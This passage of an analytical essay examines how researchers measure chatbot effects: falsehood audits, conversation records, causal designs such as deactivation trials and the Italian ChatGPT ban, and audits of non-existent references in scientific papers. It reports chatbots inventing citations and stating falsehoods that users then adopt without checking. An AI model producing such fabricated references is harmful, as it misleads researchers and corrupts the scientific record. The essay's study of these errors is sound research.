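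New questions avoid this but may be easier or harder than the old ones. The choice of questions can even reverse a ranking of chatbots. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers and ChatGPT in 40%, according to Euronews (2025). In *Introducing NewsBench*, forumai found at least one inaccuracy in 41% of Claude's answers and 9% of ChatGPT's. The models may have changed between the two tests, but the tests also measured different things. NewsGuard looks for well-known falsehoods, while forumai also counted small errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

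Auditors can deal with part of this by asking both the old and new questions for one round. If the same chatbots fail 30% of the old set and 40% of the new set in the same week, the ten-point gap comes from the questions, and the auditors can allow for it when they extend the series. They can also keep some questions secret so that developers can't fix the chatbots' answers to those specific questions.

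A change of model matters less if the aim is to record what chatbots tell people. When OpenAI replaces the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, its users start to get different answers, and an audit of the free version should record the difference. Repeated audits can't show whether the new model, a new filter or better web pages caused the change, or what people went on to believe.

### Records of real conversations

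Audits also leave out n, the number of people who ask each question. Metaxa and Engler cite an estimate that language models account for 2.9% of all time spent online, but time spent doesn't show what anyone was told. To learn that, researchers need conversations, which they can get in four main ways.

Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, which ChatGPT's users can download. They can also use public collections such as WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. Another option is to recruit a browser panel, a group of volunteers who install software that logs the pages they visit. Researchers can also rely on what companies publish. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and its academic co-authors used software to sort about a million conversations by topic, without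 anyone reading them.

| Source | Who or what is missing | What privacy allows | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | People who won't share private conversations; deleted chats | Full text with the donor's consent, though it may name other people who never agreed | Donors, as long as companies offer a download |
| WildChat | Most ordinary users, who have never visited the site; things people won't type when someone is recording | Full text, after the creators removed personal details | The creators, who let other researchers download it |
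| Browser panels | Conversations in phone apps; people who refuse tracking | Usually addresses and times of visits; text only if volunteers agree to its capture | The firm or university that runs the panel |
| Company usage studies | Users of rival chatbots; people whose data the company excludes | Totals by topic, with no text for outsiders | The company |

Donated logs probably come closest to a record of exposure, because they contain the answers as well as the questions and can go back years. They also capture the effects of memory features, which audits with blank accounts miss. But the groups of donors are too small to pick up rare errors. If ChatGPT gave the same false claim to one in 10,000 of its 1.2 billion users, 120,000 people would receive it, but a panel of 1,000 donors would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

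Only the companies have logs large enough to find such cases, and they have little reason to look for them publicly. Metaxa and Engler expect the companies to behave as social media companies did, offering researchers access half-heartedly and sometimes taking legal action against studies they disliked. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect people who audit chatbots or study their users. They also ask companies to make research queries cheaper, which would help researchers estimate p but not n. A company could help with n without releasing conversations by running researchers' code on its own logs and returning only the counts, though it would still decide which questions to accept.

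## How can a cause be shown when almost everyone already uses chatbots?

If fifteen-year-olds read worse without help in 2026 than in 2022, the spread of chatbots might be the cause, but other things changed in those years too. The 2026 group were about nine when the pandemic closed their schools, and they grew up with more short videos than earlier teenagers. Some exams also changed, such as the SAT, an American college-entrance test that moved to a shorter digital format in 2024. The same problem arises in science. Paper mills, which are companies that sell fabricated research articles, were growing before ChatGPT existed, so a rise in bad papers since 2022 needn't have come from chatbots.

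Comparing places with and without chatbots would account for changes that affect everyone. But *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI released ChatGPT around the world at once, while schools were still recovering from the pandemic. Researchers therefore have to create differences in chatbot use, or find differences that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

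### Paying people to stop

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a chatbot, so the groups should on average be alike in every other way. Since nearly everyone has used one, it is now easier to take chatbots away from some users than to give them to people who have never used them. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018, when they paid people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. Those people then knew less about the news, but they were also less polarised and somewhat happier.

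*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day, paying them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th.

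Zhao and colleagues didn't measure knowledge, but others could add a knowledge test, taken without a chatbot, to the same design. They would need a larger sample, because the loneliness result implies a standard error of about 0.045, and a trial with that precision would miss a true effect of 0.05 about four times in five. Dropout is another weakness, since 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the two groups were no longer comparable.

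A short deactivation trial also can't detect lasting damage, because it only picks up effects that reverse quickly. If three years of chatbot use have weakened people's ability to check a statistic, both groups start the trial with that weakness, and two weeks without AI won't remove it.

To observe slow damage, researchers would have to keep some people away from chatbots for a year or more, and fewer and fewer people would agree to that. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it repeated a trial on software developers. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150, and randomly chose which of their tasks they could do with AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial was therefore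 missing many of the people and tasks for which AI probably made the most difference. The lower pay probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

Researchers can let everyone use a chatbot and randomise which kind they get. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomised the mode of interaction and the type of conversation. Neither had a significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used it more.

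Participants in such trials can also use other chatbots in their own time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-running trial of personalised chatbots, reran its analyses adjusting for how often people said they used AI elsewhere, and the overall pattern of results held. That eases the concern about bias, but even an eight-week trial, like a recent one on political persuasion, covers little of the time over which degradation would build up.

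### Encouragement designs and sample size

Researchers can leave everyone free to use chatbots and randomly choose some people to receive a nudge, such as a free subscription or a weekly reminder to do one task unaided. They then compare everyone who got the nudge, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use gives the average effect on the people whose use changed.

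This method works only if the nudge affects the outcome through chatbot use alone. A reminder to work unaided might also prompt students to revise more, and researchers would then mistake the effect of the extra revision for an effect of using the chatbot less. The method also assumes that the nudge leads nobody to use the chatbot more. The result applies only to people whose habits the nudge changed, which may exclude the heaviest users.

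*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial that gave some patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17.1% of them used it. The estimated effects on users were about five times as large as the differences between patients with access and those without. Among users, for example, the chatbot raised the likelihood of a diagnostic test by an estimated 16.1 percentage points.

Low take-up makes small effects very expensive to detect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

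n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect on people whose use changes | Share whose use changes | Visible effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 | 174 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 6,300 |
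| 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 | 25,000 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 | 157,000 |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is small but plausible for slow damage. On an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 15, it is three-quarters of a mark, which no pupil or teacher would notice. If it recurred every year and accumulated, it would reach half a standard deviation in ten years. A study that shifted chatbot use by 20 percentage points by encouraging one group would need 157,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05. A panel of 26,811 Chinese students is about a sixth the size of one such group.

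Paying people to abstain reduces the number of participants needed but costs more per person. Paying 6,300 people $40 a week would cost about $9 million over a 36-week school year. Researchers would need fewer participants if they tested everyone beforehand. If the earlier test correlates at r with the final one, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the sample falls from 6,300 people per group to about 2,300.

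### Breaks in a trend

School and publishing records already cover enough people, but nobody randomised which of those people used chatbots. One way to use such records is an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a trend to the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, extend it forward, and treat the gap between the extended trend and the actual data as the effect of chatbots. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without chatbots and that nothing else disturbed it.

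The method works best when a cause arrives suddenly and acts quickly, but chatbots spread gradually. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that AI-assisted writing in biomedical papers has risen continually since early 2023, and that about nine papers in ten showed signs of it by the end of 2025. Slow degradation would therefore appear as a change in slope rather than a sudden drop, making it much harder to distinguish from the slow effects of the pandemic or social media.

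It can help to compare something chatbots could easily affect with something they couldn't. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which AI could easily do students' work with courses in which it couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. In this design, called difference-in-differences, if marks rise by five points in the first type of course and two in the second, the estimated effect is three points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both types equally, but the design assumes that without ChatGPT, marks in both would have changed by the same amount.

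*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* uses school holidays to gauge how much students use ChatGPT for schoolwork. In 2023 and 2024, US Google searches for ChatGPT were over 50% higher when schools were in session than in summer. The author took the size of this gap in each area as a sign of how much of the local use was for schoolwork, and found almost no relationship between the gap and high school test scores. The author also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, to check whether uneven recovery from the pandemic was distorting the result. It found no effect among pupils in grades 3 to 8, most of whom were probably too young to use ChatGPT much.

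Comparing areas can't reveal harm that was the same everywhere. The method has also stopped working, because by 2025 people used ChatGPT for so many other things that use no longer dipped in summer.

### Staggered adoption

When a technology reaches different places at different times, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Facebook did this by accident. It opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the differences in timing to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health. ChatGPT had no such roll-out, but schools and employers have bought AI tools and changed their rules at different times. The usual way to analyse such data is an event study:

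Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + Σ β(k)·[t − adoption(i) = k] + error

Here Y(i,t) is an outcome, such as the average unaided test score of school i in year t. a(i) captures lasting differences between that school and others, and b(t) captures whatever affected every school in that year. The bracket equals 1 if year t is k years after the school adopted the tool and 0 otherwise, so β(2) is the estimated effect two years after adoption. Σ adds the terms for all values of k. Researchers normally leave out k = −1, the year before adoption, and measure every other β against it.

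Negative values of k provide a check. A tool can't affect scores before a school has it, so β(−3) and β(−2) should be close to zero. If they aren't, scores at adopting schools were already following a different trend. Values close to zero don't rule out a different trend, because noisy data can hide one. They also don't rule out the effect of another change made at the same time. For example, a new head teacher might buy chatbot licences and cut reading lessons in the same term.

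Another problem arises when adoption dates vary and effects grow over time. Suppose the tool lowers one school's average by 1 point in 2024, 2 points by 2025 and 4 points by 2026. A second school adopts it in 2026 and immediately loses 1 point, while the first loses 2 points between 2025 and 2026. An analyst who uses the first school as the comparison will conclude that adoption raised the second school's scores by 1 point, even though it lowered scores at both schools.

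A regression that estimates a single average effect can include many such comparisons. Estimating a separate β for each year helps, but the estimates can still be wrong if early and late adopters respond differently. Newer methods solve this by comparing adopters only with schools that have not yet adopted. But when nearly every school has adopted, few are left to compare with.

### When the adoption date depends on the outcome

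Researchers often have to infer when someone began to use AI. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues dated each scientist's adoption from the first abstract that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. They found that output rose afterwards by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the author group and paper repository.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this dating rule produces an increase even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers, and people are more likely to have no flagged papers in months when they write little. In their model, if the detector flags 20% of papers at random, output in that month averages 80% of its normal level, so a return to normal looks like a 25% rise.

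They confirmed this with placebo tests on real data. When they reproduced the original analysis, output rose about 43% after "adoption". It rose about 45% when they dated adoption from the first abstract containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper", and about 35% when they flagged papers at random.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artefact is real but too small to explain the whole increase. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, the increase after genuine detections was about 13% larger than after random flags. A more conservative comparison group gave an increase of about 7%. They don't claim that AI caused the increase, since scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

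Some association therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original figures. The same error could just as easily create false evidence about learning. If researchers dated a student's adoption of AI from the first flagged essay, students who wrote more essays would tend to "adopt" earlier, whether or not they used AI more.

### The Italian suspension and service outages

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country until late April. Users had no say in this, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries without worrying about who had chosen to stop. They still had to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way over that period.

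Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, analysed the activity of more than 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 3 April with the same days a week earlier, to avoid the Easter holiday. During the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a sizeable but short-lived fall in output instead.

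Italians could still use AI at work during the ban, because GitHub's AI coding assistant still worked and some people got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) improves on the four-day comparison by following developers in Italy, France and Portugal week by week before, during and after the ban. Including the weeks after the ban helps test the cause, since any change caused by losing ChatGPT should reverse when access returns.

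Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, the share prices of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. The drop reflects investors' expectations, but the ban was too short to show whether Italians' knowledge would have recovered or declined without chatbots.

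Service outages are shorter but more frequent. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT was down, which suggests that many investors rely on it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) identified 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Researchers now have more outages to study, since days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

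The design assumes that outages happen at random. If heavy demand causes them, they will tend to fall on busy days, when people might have behaved differently anyway. Users can also switch to a rival chatbot during an outage. An outage can show how much people depend on a chatbot while it lasts, but not whether years of use have made them worse at managing without one.

### New York and Los Angeles

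A longer interruption began this autumn. On 2 September 2026, New York City banned student-facing AI in its schools up to eighth grade (about age fourteen) and allowed older students a limited set of approved tools. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on school devices for its estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

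Researchers could compare changes in these districts' test scores with changes in other large districts in the same states, whose pupils take the same tests. They would first need to measure how much the restrictions reduce chatbot use, because pupils can still use their own phones and computers at home. If use falls by only 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would again appear as a difference of only 0.01.

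New York's 600,000 pupils help less than the earlier calculation's figure of 157,000 would suggest, because that calculation assumed that each person was randomly assigned separately. Here a whole district changed its policy at once, and a new reading curriculum or a bad flu season could move all its scores together. If districts' average scores typically drift apart by 0.03 standard deviations a year, a difference of 0.01 would be undetectable.

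The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of restricting AI. New York announced a new screen-time policy together with its ban, and Los Angeles had restricted screen time earlier in the summer. If scores rise, either the AI restrictions or the screen-time rules could be responsible. New York also plans AI pilots in some schools, which may allow a better comparison. If the city chose the pilot schools by lottery, researchers could compare them with other schools in the district under the same screen-time rules. Researchers should start soon because the restrictions may not last. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and had begun to change course by the following summer.

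### Spillovers and changing models

All these designs compare people who are more exposed to chatbots with people who are less exposed, so they miss any harm that reaches both groups. Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to write a worksheet, and its subtle errors lower every pupil's exam score by two marks. Pupils who also use a chatbot for homework lose one more mark. Comparing them with classmates who don't shows a loss of one mark, although chatbots lowered their scores by three. The designs also miss benefits that reach both groups, such as when the worksheet is better than the one the teacher would have written alone.

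Assigning whole schools at random would capture effects within a school, but it requires far more pupils. If 10% of the variation in scores lies between schools and 100 pupils in each school take the test, the required sample rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. Each group would then need about 68,000 people instead of 6,300, spread over more than 680 schools. Even this wouldn't capture effects that spread through textbooks, news and research. Nine out of ten new biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance, so even a doctor who has never used a chatbot reads text that one helped to write. We may therefore learn little about shared damage to public knowledge from research on chatbot users.

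The chatbots also change during any long study. In METR's first trial, AI made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. Those who returned for the later trial appeared to be 18% faster with AI, although that estimate is uncertain. In an event study, the effect "one year after adoption" reflects a year with 2024 models at one school and 2026 models at another, so β(1) averages the effects of quite different products. A long trial can still estimate the effect of access to the chatbots available in those years, but it can't show how much each one contributed or whether the next one will have the same effect.

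### Using early results to predict late ones

If slow damage takes ten years to appear, an early warning would be more useful than a precise answer in 2036. Researchers in medicine and economics use surrogate outcomes, which are early measures that predict later outcomes. For example, tumour size may predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine several surrogates.

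Suppose a trial finds that chatbot use lowers unaided scores by 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.02 in reading. In separate, older data, pupils who score one standard deviation higher in maths are 8 percentage points more likely to finish school, and those who score one standard deviation higher in reading are 5 points more likely. The predicted effect of chatbot use is therefore a fall of 0.05 × 8 + 0.02 × 5, or 0.5 percentage points, in the share of pupils who finish school. Athey and colleagues tested this approach on a Californian job-training programme, and six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the effect measured over nine years.

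The method requires a sound estimate of the early effects. It also requires that the whole long-term effect passes through the early measures, and that those measures predict the later outcome in the same way in both sets of data. The last two conditions may not hold for chatbots. Chatbots might weaken pupils' willingness to check a claim without lowering their maths scores. Any data that follow pupils for ten years also begin before ChatGPT, when an adult who was bad at maths couldn't ask a chatbot for help.

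A badly chosen surrogate can fail to track the outcome at all. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, customer-service agents who used an AI assistant got better ratings from customers, but the trial's measure of whether the agents had resolved the problem did not change significantly. Students' satisfaction with a chatbot could be just as poor a guide to what they learn.

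Technology companies have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of 200 experiments.

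The exceptions include changes to the quality of content, the kind that matters here. Facebook once weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. These experiments measured how much people used a site rather than what they knew, but they show that a fall in quality can look like an improvement at first. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that surrogates can't replace long experiments, because only a long experiment can show whether the surrogate predicted the right result.

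## How many non-existent references have entered the scientific record?

Most errors in scientific papers are hard to count because someone who knows the subject has to judge each statement. Non-existent references are easier to count. A reference gives a title, authors, a journal and a year, and software can look these up in databases that list most published research. Millions of references can be checked this way without expert judgment. Careful authors almost never cite a work that doesn't exist, so even a small number of such references is evidence that some authors were careless.

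One invented reference may do little damage. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dentistry paper had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints (papers posted online before peer review). A co-author said that the reference came from a chatbot's suggestion and did not affect the paper's conclusions. Even if so, the error got past the authors, the reviewers and the journal. Invented references therefore let researchers observe how often people adopt one kind of chatbot mistake without checking it.

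### Counting the excess over a baseline

The broadest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who are not the team behind the deactivation trial, drew on four collections. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, is a library of biomedical journal articles, from which they took a 10% random sample. They worked as follows:

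1. They extracted the references from each paper. For 60.9% of arXiv papers they could read the authors' source files, and for the rest they had to recover the references from PDFs.
2. Software looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed for small differences in wording. It matched 95.1% of the references.
3. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaner titles cut it to 1.54%.
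4. They searched Google Scholar for whatever was left. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.
5. They compared the share that still had no match with the share in papers from before chatbots spread.

The comparison is necessary because some references had no match even in 2021, when authors misprinted titles and cited obscure journals. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The estimated share of invented references in month t is u(t) − b, where u(t) is the unmatched share that month and b is the earlier, stable share.

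Suppose 0.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.8% have none now. Out of a million references, 8,000 are now unmatched, but 5,000 of those would probably have been unmatched anyway. That leaves an estimate of 3,000, though the method can't show which references those are.

| Collection | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
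| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last figure must refer to the whole of PubMed Central, because the sample has only about 280,000 references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

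They regard this as a lower bound. The software checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The fourth step also counts an invented work as real once several papers have cited it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

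The rise seems to come mainly from many papers with a few unmatched references each, rather than from a few fraudulent papers full of invented ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had none rose by 0.1. The other collections showed the same pattern, though on SSRN the share of papers with at least half unmatched also rose by 2 points. This is consistent with authors accepting a batch of chatbot suggestions, most of them genuine, without looking up every one.

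Researchers whose papers cited non-existent references tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named author of an affected paper had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last-named author of a comparable paper. In PubMed Central the gap was 27%. People writing alone or in small teams also had higher rates of non-existent references. By 2025 the affected authors had caught up in output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may be helping inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of inaccurate work, but I am cautious about that inference.

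Junior researchers who stay in science tend to publish more each year anyway. Selecting people by their later papers can also easily create an apparent rise in productivity, as the dispute over Kusumegi and colleagues' figures shows. Those figures came from several of the same researchers.

The names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any existing author. When they did match someone, that person had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references, and was somewhat more likely to have a male name. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If chatbots suggested those too, they may be shifting credit towards famous researchers through real works, and a search for invented references would not detect that shift.

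### How many get past moderators and editors

Volunteer moderators screen papers before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found an excess rate of invented references of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators weren't auditing reference lists, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of invented references were still in papers that the moderators accepted.

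Journals did little better at removing invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Any unmatched references to real but unindexed works would inflate this figure, since editors have no reason to remove them. Rates were lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

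Naddaf and Quill report seemingly contradictory evidence from Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The company flags about ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. Both findings can be true if editors reject many bad manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept. A study that follows only preprints that were later published leaves out the rejected manuscripts.

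### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, nearly published a non-existent reference himself. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew such tools invent things. A journal editor then queried a reference that didn't exist, which the chatbot had added and he had missed.

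His team's audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026, covers about 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. The team began with the identifiers that many references carry, such as a DOI, a permanent code that leads to one publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the team counted a reference as fabricated if the record behind its identifier didn't match the citation and the title couldn't be found in major databases. A language model helped screen out harmless discrepancies, such as shortened titles, and human reviewers checked some of the results. Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%.

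Out of 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained fabricated references. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. In the worst case Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked in a surgical paper were fabricated.

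Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This matters because doctors' guidelines often draw on reviews. But reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz points out, so each reference may be no more likely to be fake.

Topaz told ThePrint that "98.4% of the papers we flagged remain in the literature without correction." Some of those papers were only weeks old when the audit ended, so journals had little time to act on them. The figure is still striking, because others date from 2023 and 2024.

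### Smaller audits with more checking by hand

Naddaf and Quill, journalists at *Nature*, worked with the company Grounded AI, which randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

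If 65 in about 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain at least one non-existent reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 85,000 to 140,000. The true number is probably higher, because the software flagged some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, and smaller publishers have fewer resources for screening.

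Computer scientists have audited their own conferences, which publish much of the field's research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had passed three to five reviewers.

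| Audit | What it covers | Publications from 2025 with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% or more |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 2.6% |

Zhao and colleagues' figures are closer to the last three rows than to the first. In each of their collections, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by 2 percentage points or more.

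### Why the two large audits disagree

The gap between the two teams' estimates is wider when we count references instead of papers. The Lancet team found 4,046 fabricated references, about 0.004% of those they checked. Zhao and colleagues' rate is 0.27%, about 65 times as high, although both teams used PubMed Central.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The Lancet figure is an average over more than three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare, while the 0.27% is for August 2025. The Lancet papers had about 39 checked references each, and affected papers had an average of 1.4 fabricated ones. The 2025 rate of one affected paper in 458 therefore means that about 0.008% of references were fabricated. Using this 2025 rate halves the gap, to a factor of about 34.

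The denominators probably matter more. The Lancet team found 125.6 million references but checked only the 97.1 million with a usable identifier. Practical Neurology lists the exclusion of references without PubMed identifiers among the audit's limitations. Publishers often add identifiers by looking up the cited work, and they can't find one for a work that doesn't exist, so invented references are likely to be concentrated in the 23% that the team left out. This would explain the whole remaining gap if about 1.2% of the excluded references were invented. That is plausible, and someone could test it by checking a few thousand of them by hand.

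The two teams also set different standards of proof. The Lancet audit counted a case only if it failed several checks in a row. The team estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many fabrications it had missed, so its count is close to a list of definite cases. Zhao and colleagues count everything above the baseline, including the effect of any other change since 2022 that makes references harder to match. If ordinary matching failures had risen by 0.1 percentage points, more than a third of the 0.27% would not be fabrications.

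Such failures greatly inflated the first results of a third audit. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. After a reader's question, he rechecked the same papers using their source files. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. The original software had misread identifiers in PDFs and extracted no references from 16 of the papers. None of the flagged citations that he could later trace was fabricated, and nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers the software had failed to read.

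This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' estimate less, because subtracting a baseline removes any parsing error that stays constant. İlter's corrected rate is also much closer to theirs than to the Lancet team's, although his sample is small. Eleven of his 13 cases came from two papers, but this can still fit the finding that invented references are thinly spread. The paper with the most had seven among 336 references, or about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues would have classed it as lightly affected.

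The 0.004% is best read as a minimum for references with identifiers, and the 0.27% as an estimate for all references, which depends on the baseline being stable. The true rate for biomedical papers in 2025 was probably much closer to 0.27%. Even at that rate, more than 99% of references were to real works. Neither audit counts real papers cited for claims they don't make.

### Are chatbots the cause?

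Some authors have admitted that a chatbot produced their non-existent references, but these few admissions can't explain a rise across millions of papers. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that *PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 after its authors said they had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found.

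Zhao and colleagues found that, across the subfields of arXiv, the rate of invented references correlates at 0.44 with AI use, which they estimated from the wording of abstracts. Individual papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more invented references. Other factors could still explain much of the variation. For example, researchers who use AI to improve their English may also cite more regional journals that databases miss, so their real references could be counted as invented. But they were citing the same journals before 2023, so this could explain the rise only if they now write a larger share of papers.

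Paper mills are harder to rule out. Topaz described one journal that published 11 papers on unrelated topics under the same two names in a year, with 15 fabricated references among them, which looks like mass production. Mills existed before ChatGPT, but they can use chatbots too, so the two explanations overlap. Topaz said that mills and changes in indexing and peer review had probably contributed, and that his audit could not determine the cause. If we take the 2023 rate as the baseline for all the older causes, about nine-tenths of the affected papers in early 2026 are in excess of it.

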